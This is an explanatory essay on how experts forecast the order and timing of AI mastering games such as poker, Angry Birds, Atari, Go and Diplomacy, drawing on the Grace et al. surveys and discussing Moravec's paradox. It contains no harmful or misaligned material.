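# Forecasters' errors about which games AI would master first, and Moravec's paradox

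## What it means to rank games by difficulty for a machine

Computer scientists were working out how a machine might play chess before any machine could. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, name Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann among those who tried. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion. Programs have also surpassed expert players at backgammon, checkers, Go and many Atari video games. Games are well suited to comparing machines with people because they have fixed rules and a score, so people rarely dispute who won.

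People have also tried to predict which game AI would master next and which would take longest, and some of those rankings look odd in hindsight. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. A year later, 45 people at an AI conference played against the four best programs at Angry Birds, a video game that a child can learn in minutes, and 44 of them beat all four (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018, *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*).

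To judge whether a forecaster who expected the opposite was wrong, we need to know what they meant by "difficult" and how well the machine had to play. Forecasters often leave both vague.

### The four games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fit on a page, but the board allows about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Both players can see every stone, so Go is a game of perfect information.

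A program for Go also has an exact simulator, which uses only the rules to compute what follows from any move, so the AI can try moves before playing them. This makes self-play possible, in which a program improves by playing many games against copies of itself. AlphaZero, built by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, started from random moves. At each turn it searched many continuations in the simulator, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the actual result and the moves the search had favoured. After eight hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

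In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a version of poker for two players, each player holds two cards that the other cannot see. The dealer then turns up more cards for both to use, in three rounds, and the players bet, match a bet, or fold and lose what they have put in. The private cards are hidden information, meaning facts that one player has and others cannot see. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) counts more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in this game, which puts it close to Go in size. (Fixing the size of every bet cuts the count to under 10¹⁴.) A poker program can still have an exact simulator, since a computer can deal cards, but hidden information changes the reasoning. The right bet depends on what the opponent probably holds. The opponent's earlier bets are evidence of that, but how to read them depends on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards.

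Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each playing one of Europe's great powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to control 18 wins. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) sets aside half an hour for talks before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. Players may promise anything and break any promise. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Because every army and fleet has the same strength, an attacker needs support from another unit to push out a defender, and that unit often belongs to another player. Luck plays no part after the players draw their countries. Everyone sees the board, but players don't know what the others have said to each other in private or what they are about to do.

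Self-play is less dependable in Diplomacy than in Go or poker. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play will in principle produce a strategy that does not lose on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this guarantee does not hold in games that involve cooperation. A program that has only played with copies of itself may settle on habits that make no sense to a human ally.

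Angry Birds has one player and no opponent. The player fires birds from a slingshot at structures of wood, ice and stone, and solves a level by destroying all the pigs in and around them. The player chooses the angle and speed of each shot and, for some birds, when to trigger a special ability. Playing well requires predicting how objects will fly, fall and collide. In the annual AIBIRDS contest, a program receives only screenshots, the same view a person has, and is not given the exact mass or friction of the blocks, so it cannot simulate shots exactly. Two of the ten entrants in 2017 built approximate simulators, and Stephenson and colleagues observed that differences from the real game sometimes led such programs to take very poor shots. Even with exact physics, a program would still have to search a continuous range of possible shots.

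### Getting the order wrong and getting the date wrong

A game milestone is a stated level of play at a particular game, such as beating the best human players. An AI system has either reached it or not, and when one reaches it, people say the game has "fallen".

A forecaster makes a timing error by getting the date of a milestone wrong, and an ordering error by predicting that AI will master one game before another when it masters the other first. Suppose that AI masters game A in 2016 and game B in 2018. A forecaster who predicted 2026 for A and 2028 for B made timing errors of ten years on both games but ranked them correctly. Another who predicted 2018 for A and 2017 for B made smaller timing errors, of two years and one year, but also made an ordering error.

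Errors about order can also be identified sooner than errors about dates. Once machines have mastered game B but not game A, anyone who predicted that A would come first is wrong about the order. The size of their error about A's date can't be known until machines master A, which may take decades.

Levermore (2023) tried something like this separation on real forecasts from the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey covered 32 AI milestones, some of them games. Levermore graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, which keeps the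 milestones in the same order, worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31.

Levermore took this as slight evidence that the researchers had some idea of which areas would progress fastest. The evidence does seem slight, because the test used only one random shuffle. Shuffling also changes each milestone's date as well as its place in the order, so the test does not cleanly separate the effects of the two.

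### Four ways to measure how hard a game feels

Felt difficulty is how hard a task seems to the people who do it or watch it. How hard it is to build a machine that does the task is a separate matter, and whether one is any guide to the other is the main question about these forecasts. But felt difficulty is not a single quantity either. There are at least four ways to measure it:

- the effort people feel while playing
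- the years they need to master the game
- the share of people who can play it at all
- the time that one task, such as a game or a level, takes.

Angry Birds is easy by most of these measures. Stephenson and colleagues say that people solve its levels with little cognitive effort, and their contest allowed ten minutes for four levels. Go is not very hard if judged by the share of people who can play it, but it is extremely hard if judged by years to mastery. Almost anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon, and more than 46 million people know how to play. But a beginner may lose hundreds of games before winning regularly, and the survey by Grace and colleagues put the number of games Lee Sedol had played in his lifetime at around 50,000. A professional game can last six hours.

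The rules of poker are simple and a hand lasts a minute or two, but people spend whole careers getting better at the game.

Diplomacy is the hardest of the four games if difficulty is measured by playing time. A game at the table runs from four to twelve hours. Online or by mail, a single round can take one to three days, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). Yet players spend most of that time talking to other people, which nearly everyone does every day, and the publisher recommends the game for ages 12 and up. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people long thought Diplomacy was beyond the reach of AI because success depends on social coordination as much as on tactics. A forecaster who considered only the strain that players feel when they chat and bargain might well have thought it was within reach.

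A forecaster who says that machines will master the "easier" game first is being vague unless they say how they measure difficulty. Ranking games by effort may produce a different order from ranking them by years of study.

Angry Birds takes minutes to learn, but that doesn't make it easy to play better than anyone else. In the 2017 contest, the best person scored 178,290 points and the best program 73,540. A program has to clear some levels to match a beginner, but to match the winner it has to plan several shots ahead on levels it has never seen and score more than twice as many points as the best program did.

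### The human bar

The human bar is the level of human play a machine must match to reach a milestone. It might be the level of a novice, a typical player, a professional or the best player in the world. Changing the bar can change whether the same program, playing the same game, reaches the milestone.

The earlier AIBIRDS contests show how much a milestone depends on which humans the program must beat. In 2013 half of the human entrants did better than the best program. In 2014 a third did, and in 2015 and 2016 the best program ranked among the top eighth of the people who took part. Programs would therefore have reached the milestone "beats a typical entrant" by 2014, but they still had not reached "beats the best entrant" by 2016. The organisers then made the levels much harder for 2017, so nearly everyone beat the programs again. The milestone therefore also depends on the choice of levels,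 even when nobody mentions it.

The result was similar in StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, but at a much higher level of play. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the very best. Whether AI had mastered StarCraft by then depends on whether the forecaster meant reaching that rank or beating the best players.

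Even a careful list can mix its bars. These are some of the game milestones that Grace and colleagues put to researchers:

| Game | Human bar | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all Atari games | Better than novices | 20 minutes of practice, no game-specific knowledge |
| A randomly chosen computer game | About as good as a novice | Under 10 minutes of play |
| All Atari games | Better than professional game testers | No game-specific knowledge |
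| Angry Birds | Better than the best players | New levels |
| StarCraft II | Beats the best players | None on practice |
| Go | Beats the best players | No more practice games than those players have had |
| Poker | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker | None on practice |

The survey's Go entry asked when a program would win after only a human lifetime's worth of practice. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey went out, but it had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself. Readers can easily confuse these two milestones because both are called "Go", but a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

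Two milestones can therefore be compared only if the standard of play for each is stated. Whether AI mastered Diplomacy before Angry Birds, for example, depends on the standard. Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues entered in an online league in 2022, played 40 games and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. That is strong play, but it is a lower standard than "better than the best players", which the survey required for Angry Birds. Measured by rank among human entrants, the Angry Birds programs of 2015 and 2016 were not far behind Cicero, though people at a conference and regulars in a Diplomacy league are quite different groups.

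### Four views of what decides the order

Moravec's paradox, which takes its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the claim that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines, while skills people find demanding, such as chess, are easy for them. It is one of four views about why games have fallen in the order they have:

- On Moravec's view, games that rely on effortless human skills fall late, and games that demand hard conscious thought fall early.
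- A game falls when enough researchers choose to work on it, so the order mostly records what they found interesting or could get funding for.
- The formal structure of a game decides, including whether it has hidden information, whether an exact simulator exists and whether self-play works.
- What is harder for people comes later for machines, and the apparent exceptions are few or come from careless comparison.

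## Which games experts expected to fall first, and which did

The fullest record of the order in which experts expected AI to master games is a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

### What Grace and colleagues asked

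Respondents estimated when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, defines a task as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could get an AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would decide to try.

Seven of the tasks involve playing games to the standards in the earlier table of human bars. For StarCraft II, the program also had to win at least half of its games against the best players and play from a video of the screen. Below, "Atari in 20 minutes" means beating novices at half of the Atari games, and "Go from few games" means the version of Go with a human lifetime's practice.

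An eighth task mentions games, but it asks a program to explain its moves to a layman, not to play.

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers from each half. The last column gives the published figure, which combines the two halves.

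| Task | Number of answers | Years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Years to a 50% chance, halves combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 37 | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Angry Birds | 39 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90% | 3 |
| StarCraft II from video | 24 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70% | 6 |
| Atari in 20 minutes | 33 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Go from few games | 42 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
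| All Atari games | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Random game | 44 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25% | 12.4 |

Each survey respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random, so only about four of the 352 respondents would have seen both poker and Angry Birds. No respondent ranked these games, so any order comes from comparing the answers of different small groups.

The answers also differed greatly depending on whether people were asked for the number of years or the chance of success. For learning Go from few games, people asked for years gave an even chance of success within 8.5 years, while those asked for chances gave only a 10% chance within ten years. Depending on the question, the median respondent thought either 28 or 16 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not to be achieved within a decade. Grace (2017), who reported those counts, thought the answers were not very reliable but better than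 nothing.

### Why Angry Birds and poker swap places

Respondents who gave years expected AI to master poker first, with earlier dates than for Angry Birds at all three levels of confidence. But Lubin's press account of the paper, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, listed three years for Angry Birds and four for poker, rounded up from the paper's 3.6.

Grace and colleagues do not comment on the reversal, but the way they combined the answers probably explains it. They fitted a gamma curve, which rises smoothly from 0% towards 100% over time, to each respondent's three numbers. They then averaged the curves of all respondents in both halves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The result is the midpoint of an averaged curve, although Lubin described it as the date the median respondent gave.

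This method includes the people who gave chances, and they were much more confident about Angry Birds than about poker. Their answers contain no year for a 50% chance, so that year comes from the fitted curve. In the simplest gamma curve, the chance of success stays the same from year to year. On that curve, a task with a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years reaches 50% after 3.0 years, and one with a 70% chance reaches it after 5.8 years. The actual fits used all three numbers and more flexible curves, so they would differ in detail. But the half that gave chances would still tend to place Angry Birds far enough ahead of poker to outweigh poker's one-year lead in the other half.

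A third method also puts Angry Birds first. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define a respondent's gamma curve. This gave an even chance of AI mastering Angry Birds by the second half of 2020 and poker by the middle of 2021. For all Atari games, their method gave late 2033, compared with about 2025 from the original paper's method and 2026 from the plain median. The same answers therefore produced Atari forecasts up to about eight years apart, depending on the method.

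The respondents expected both games to fall soon. About 19 people answered each version of each question, so a lead of a year or less for either game doesn't establish which one they expected to fall first.

### Which milestones AI reached

In July 2019, Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at Texas hold'em. Pluribus did not enter the World Series of Poker, but the task only required play good enough to win it, and the people who have graded the survey agree that Pluribus met that standard. The plain median forecast of three years was almost exactly right.

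The Atari result is harder to judge. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 games in a standard set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, went through what the task required:

- **Were the humans professional testers?** For at least 49 of the games, yes. They were not necessarily good players, though. A tester practised each game for about two hours, and Grace easily found higher scores online for some of the games.
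- **Did the program have knowledge of particular games?** Apparently not, although the phrase is ambiguous.
- **Does 57 games count as all of them?** There are hundreds of Atari games. But the people who assembled the set had drawn 50 of the games at random from 123 that met some basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode. A program that masters a random sample can probably master the rest.

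Researchers had, however, been using this set of games for about eight years, so their methods might have become specialized to it. Grace thought this was unlikely to add more than a year of work, and concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. This was earlier than expected, since the median respondent had given it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021.

*Forecasting AI Progress* also counts the Atari milestone as reached. Levermore, grading the survey in February 2023, does not. The disagreement may come partly from different readings of "feasible". Levermore counted a task only if a lab had publicly done it, whereas Grace asked what a lab could do with another year of work. Grace's reading is closer to the question respondents answered. Levermore acknowledges that the grading is probably too strict, because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it.

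AlphaStar ranked high in StarCraft II, but the milestone required beating the very best players. Grace thought in 2020 that AI was close to this milestone but had not met it as stated. In 2023, Levermore judged that it was still unmet, along with the milestones for Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes, Go from few games and the random game.

Those verdicts show what labs had publicly achieved, so they don't show that the tasks were infeasible. If no well-funded lab spent a year on Angry Birds, the forecast that such a lab could master it by 2020 might have been correct even though no program won the contest. Defining the forecasts by what such a lab could do also makes it easier to credit Agent57.

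### How well the predicted order held up

Pairwise agreement is a rough score of how well forecasters predicted the order in which AI would reach milestones. It is the number of pairs they ordered correctly minus the number they got wrong, divided by the number of pairs whose real order is known. A perfect order scores 1, a fully reversed one scores -1, and guessing averages 0. A pair's order is known once AI has reached at least one of the two milestones and it is clear which came first.

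The calculation below uses six of the game tasks and leaves out the random game, which does not test any particular game. In order of plain median, the six tasks are poker (3 years), Angry Birds (4), StarCraft II from video (5), Atari in 20 minutes (5), Go from few games (8.5) and all Atari games (10). They form 15 pairs.

Suppose that Agent57 met the Atari milestone. As of early 2023, AI had then reached two of the six, with poker first and all Atari games second:

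1. Poker forms a pair with each of the other five games. The forecast put poker ahead of all of them, and it did come first, so all five pairs are right.
2. All Atari games forms a pair with each of the four games that AI had not mastered. The forecast put it behind all four, but it fell before any of them, so all four pairs are wrong.
3. The other six pairs involve only games that AI had not mastered, so their order is unknown.

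The score is (5 - 4) / 9, or 0.11. If Agent57 did not meet the milestone, only the five poker pairs are known, and all five are right, so the score is 1.0.

One disputed verdict therefore separates a perfect score from a score close to guessing. The choice of forecast matters as well:

| Forecast used for the order | Score if Agent57 counts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median years to a 50% chance | 0.11 | 1.0 |
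| Median chance within 10 years | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Paper's combined figure | 0.11 | 0.60 |

With the paper's figures, Angry Birds comes before poker, which makes one poker pair wrong. But all Atari games also come before Go learned from few games, which makes one Atari pair right. If Agent57 counts, the two changes cancel out and the score stays at 0.11. In the middle row, respondents gave poker and StarCraft the same chance, so that pair counts as neither right nor wrong.

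These scores rest on very little evidence, because the nine known pairs come from just two events. All the correct pairs reflect the early fall of poker, and all the incorrect ones reflect the early fall of Atari. A random ranking of the six games would get at least five of the nine pairs right half the time. Even the perfect score only means that the forecasters picked which of the six games would fall first, which a random guesser would do one time in six.

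Milestones reached since early 2023 could change the scores. Suppose again that Agent57 counts and that the forecasters' order comes from the plain medians. If AI masters the other four games in exactly the predicted order, the final score will be 10 correctly ordered pairs minus 4 wrongly ordered ones, divided by 15, or 0.40. (The remaining pair is a tie, because the forecast gave StarCraft and Atari in 20 minutes the same date.) If AI masters them in the reverse order, the score will be -0.27. With the paper's figures, the limits are 0.47 and -0.33. So if Agent57 counts, the forecasters' order was at best moderately good, whatever the status of those four games in late 2026. If it doesn't count, the final score could be anywhere from the current 1.0 down to -0.27.

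Grace's reading of the Atari task seems better, so 0.11 is a fairer summary than 1.0. This suggests the forecasters had little idea what order these games would fall in, though two events are too few to rule out that they knew more.

### How well the dates held up

Levermore graded all 32 tasks, not just the games. The forecasts implied that AI would have achieved about nine by then, and Levermore judged that it had achieved ten, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The overall Brier score of 0.21 comes from this grading.

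Levermore also concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The results for individual tasks support this. By Levermore's cut-off, 5.5 years after the survey, eight tasks had passed the date by which the median respondent gave AI an even chance of achieving them. Four were game tasks (poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and Atari in 20 minutes), and AI had achieved only poker. The other four were grouping images of unfamiliar objects, folding laundry, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, and AI had achieved all but folding laundry. AI had also achieved six non-game tasks well before their even-chance date of ten years, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code.

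The researchers' forecasts had a better Brier score on games than on other tasks. Under Levermore's method, which takes the highest probability whose date has passed, or 10% if none has, they scored 0.11 on the seven game-playing tasks and 0.24 on the other 25, where lower is better. Most of their error came from the six tasks that were achieved early, because the method treats each as a 10% forecast of something that happened. They were usually too optimistic about games, but they had given three of the tasks (Go from few games, all Atari games and the random game) low odds of being achieved so soon, and Levermore judged that none of the three had been.

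That result also depends on whether Agent57 counts as reaching the Atari milestone. If it does, the score for games doubles to 0.23 and their advantage over other tasks nearly disappears.

The method also improves the Angry Birds forecast's score. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by year four and a 90% chance by year six. A straight line between those points gives 80% at 5.5 years, but Levermore's rule rounds this down to 50%, which reduces the penalty for being wrong from 0.64 to 0.25.

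In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the survey's 2016 forecasts with outcomes up to 2023. He found that Angry Birds was the only task AI had not mastered by the time researchers had been 90% confident it would. Their forecasts for the other tasks he graded were too early about as often as too late.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues graded a shorter list of milestones and found that games did not lag behind other tasks. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected about four of these milestones to be reached by the start of 2022. They counted two as reached, and both were games (poker and Atari). Levermore and Alexander credited AI with several other tasks, such as writing Python code, that Zhang and colleagues did not count as achieved. Whether games were slow therefore depends on how strictly the grader interprets both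 the game and non-game tasks.

### How the Angry Birds date moved

Later surveys repeated the Angry Birds question, and the expected date kept receding.

In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues polled 296 researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Angry Birds was still the milestone they expected soonest, but the date by which they gave it an even chance had moved from 2020.6 in the 2016 survey to 2022.8. A change in the question may explain some of this delay. The 2016 question was when a task would be feasible, while the 2019 question was when someone would achieve it and make the result public, which should take longer. But the same change applied to every milestone, and the forecasts still moved earlier for 13 of the 18 that appeared in both surveys, including by almost 25 years for writing a bestselling novel.

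In 2022 AI Impacts repeated the survey with the original wording and 738 respondents. According to Alexander, the median date for Angry Birds was 2024, again the earliest on the list. The median was 2025 for StarCraft, 2027 for poker and both Atari tasks, and 2032 for Go learned from few games.

The poker date is strange, because AI had already mastered poker three years earlier. AI Impacts had kept milestones that AI had already reached so that the two surveys would match. A few respondents answered zero years, but most gave a future date. Perhaps they assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that no AI had managed when the survey closed but that ChatGPT managed about three months later. The respondents had expected AI to need between four and ten years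 to do them, so confusion about old milestones can't be the whole explanation.

Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected all 32 tasks to fall and the order in which they did. For the six games used above, the 2022 dates score about -0.2 on pairwise agreement, with or without Agent57, because respondents placed Angry Birds and StarCraft ahead of poker. This is a poor test of foresight, since poker had already fallen, but it suggests that many respondents were not following AI progress in games and did not base their dates on close knowledge of each game.

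Alexander guesses that respondents may choose a waiting time based on how hard a task sounds: about three years if it sounds easy, five to ten if moderately hard, and around fifty if very hard. If they do, they will give the same task a similar waiting time whenever they are surveyed, and its predicted date will keep moving later. Between 2016 and 2022, a fixed waiting time would have moved each date six years later. The date for Angry Birds moved four years, and the date for the typical task moved three, about halfway between a fixed date and a fixed wait.

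If this guess is right, the survey dates partly reflect how hard each task seems to respondents, and Angry Birds keeps getting an early date because it sounds easy. The evidence is indirect, because the surveys did not ask respondents how hard each task seemed. A researcher might also have had technical reasons to expect AI to master Angry Birds soon. The 2016 question mentioned the annual contest, where the best programs had recently ranked among the top eighth of human entrants.

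AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Each task received about 250 estimates, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), compared with about 40 in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that Angry Birds had slipped to third among the tasks researchers expected AI to master soonest, behind writing simple Python code and writing a good school history essay. It was still ahead of poker, which AI had mastered four years earlier. The forecasts for Angry Birds had not changed by a statistically significant amount since 2022, so the much larger sample confirmed that researchers expected AI to master the game soon.

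Another survey took place in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

### Go and Diplomacy in the surveys

The order in which games fell looks most surprising when Angry Birds is compared with Go and Diplomacy. The AI Impacts surveys can't show that experts got this comparison wrong.

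The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, which AI Impacts reused in 2022 and 2023, do not include Diplomacy. Neither do the seven tasks added in 2023, which cover programming, mathematics, machine learning research and wiring a house. Respondents therefore could not say whether they expected AI to master Diplomacy before or after Angry Birds.

The survey included Go only in a version with limited practice, not the version AlphaGo had already mastered. Respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds before this version of Go. Levermore judged that AI had mastered neither by February 2023, so the predicted order could not yet be checked.

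Specialists in game-playing programs had made their own rankings long before these surveys. Jaap van den Herik and colleagues published predictions for many games in 1991 and again in 2002. Those lists can't supply the missing comparison either, because Angry Birds wasn't released until 2009.

The surveys do contain some ordering errors, but these are less striking. If Agent57 counts as beating professional testers at all Atari games, respondents were wrong to expect that milestone to come after Angry Birds, StarCraft and Atari in 20 minutes. They also wrongly put Angry Birds ahead of poker on two of the three ways of combining their answers to the 2016 question about years and chances. Their clearest mistake about Angry Birds was its date. They were 90% confident that AI would be able to beat the best players by 2022, but no program had publicly done so by early 2023.

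## The view that machines find hard what people find easy

Moravec's paradox may explain why researchers were so confident that AI would soon master Angry Birds. People play the game with skills they hardly notice, so they may assume that a machine can learn them as easily as a child does.

### Programs that could reason and robots that could barely stack blocks

The paradox began as an observation about robots. Moravec (1991) writes in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their programs to television cameras and robot arms. The programs that only reasoned performed about as well as first-year college students. The best robot programs performed much worse than a six-month-old baby, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failing.

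The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but they needed someone to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec gave the paradox its best-known statement in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

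The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had come to a similar view by building such a robot. In the late 1960s, he and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted a machine that could play with children's building blocks. Minsky (1986) recounts in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, that they and their students spent several years writing hundreds of small programs for it. Some found the edges of blocks, some told the robot's hand apart from the blocks, and others checked that each planned step had happened. Even the rule that you don't take blocks out of a tower while you are building it turned out to be complicated. Minsky found many everyday problems much harder to program than the puzzles and games that adults consider difficult, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

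If Minsky is right, people's estimates of how hard a task is will be most misleading for the tasks they do best. An Angry Birds player can say which block they aimed at, but probably not how they knew the tower would fall to the left.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the pattern by the history of the human brain:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have needed to see and move well to survive. Natural selection has therefore had a very long time to make large parts of the brain good at both.
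2. Everyone has these skills and uses them without conscious effort, so people don't think of them as an achievement.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain is poorly organised for it, and people reason well only with concentration and training.
4. The effort people feel therefore depends on how well the brain suits a task, and is a poor guide to how much computing the task needs.

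*Mind Children* describes reasoning as a thin veneer that works only because much older knowledge of how to see and move supports it.

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, made a similar argument from evolutionary history in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He put the first vertebrates at about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million and writing at less than 5,000. On those dates, more than 99% of the time since the first vertebrates passed before humans appeared. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to stay alive.

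The title "Elephants Don't Play Chess" comes from Brooks's answer to people who kept pointing out what his robots couldn't do. His robot Herbert wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from desks, and Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs. Neither could do anything like play chess, but Brooks thought dismissing them for that was as unfair as saying an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess.

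Brooks and Moravec agree that seeing and moving are the hard part, but Brooks also thought that an intelligent system must be built up from them. Chess computers are not built this way. Brooks accepted that traditional AI could do sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings, and a board game is one. Outside such settings, reasoning may be much harder to separate from the rest of the mind, which is one reason Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the evolutionary argument.

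### How much computing a skill needs

Moravec (1998) also tried to quantify the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

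Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about three trillion instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, were about equally strong, Moravec suggested that Kasparov's brain worked at about one-thirtieth of its full efficiency in chess. People are far less efficient at arithmetic, which Moravec estimated they do at under one instruction a second.

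The chess figure is weak evidence. Moravec judged an efficiency of one-thirtieth plausible and counted the match with Deep Blue in favour of his estimate for the brain, but a much lower efficiency might have seemed plausible too. Deep Blue's method may also have used far more computing than chess requires. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, objected that the retina is too unusual to represent the whole brain, and that the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too low. If the estimate is too low, the brain is even less efficient at chess than Moravec thought, which would strengthen his point about felt difficulty.

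In his history of the field, Moravec gave another reason why computers mastered chess early. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, most AI programs ran on computers that performed about a million instructions a second. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their fastest machines in return for publicity. In 1998 a typical robotics program still had only 500 million instructions a second, about one six-thousandth of what Deep Blue had for chess. So when people compared chess programs with robots, they were also comparing computers of very different speeds.

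In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether computing power was the main obstacle. He pointed out that many AI researchers believed their programs lacked knowledge rather than speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both knowledge and computing power. He said early AI researchers had gone wrong by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

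### The age of a skill, and the case of language

The evolutionary argument assumes that an old skill will be hard to engineer. But the age of a skill only shows how much time natural selection has had to improve it. A simple skill might have reached its best form early and stayed there.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) defends the paradox but accepts that a skill's evolutionary age is not enough to predict how hard it is for machines. Basic communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people can.

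Language is a bigger problem for the argument. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) listed language with seeing, hearing and common sense among the things that come most naturally to humans and that computers did worst. Yet language arose much later than sight, and machines have since learned to converse fluently, largely from written text and without a body.

Moravec's paradox is usually stated as if the skills that feel effortless are always the ones that evolved long ago. Language feels effortless but evolved recently. A forecaster who judged by effort would have expected machines to master language late, at about the same time as walking. Judging by evolutionary age would have given a better forecast, that machines would master language well before walking.

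Brooks considered another possibility, that the dates might show evolution speeding up once animals could use symbols. In that case, AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and begin with symbols. He rejected this idea because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. Language models have made it seem more plausible than it did in 1990, at least for conversation. They started from symbols, in the form of text, but learned how to use them from examples, whereas programmers had to give the older systems their rules.

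To account for language, Erdil argues that a skill is especially hard for machines only if it is old and getting better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication between animals is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little if the others communicate badly, so selection for it was weak. Human language is recent, so evolution has had little time to refine it. Erdil therefore finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before independent robots. He adds that machines should master a skill sooner if they can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, as they can with text.

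This is a reasonable account of language, but Erdil gave it after chatbots had become fluent. Nobody can directly measure how strongly selection acted on a skill in our distant ancestors, so it is easy to choose an answer that fits what machines have already done. Including data in the explanation also weakens its link with evolution. If enough practice can make up for a skill's long evolutionary history, a forecast for Angry Birds should depend on how many levels a program can practise on as well as how long animals have been judging falling objects.

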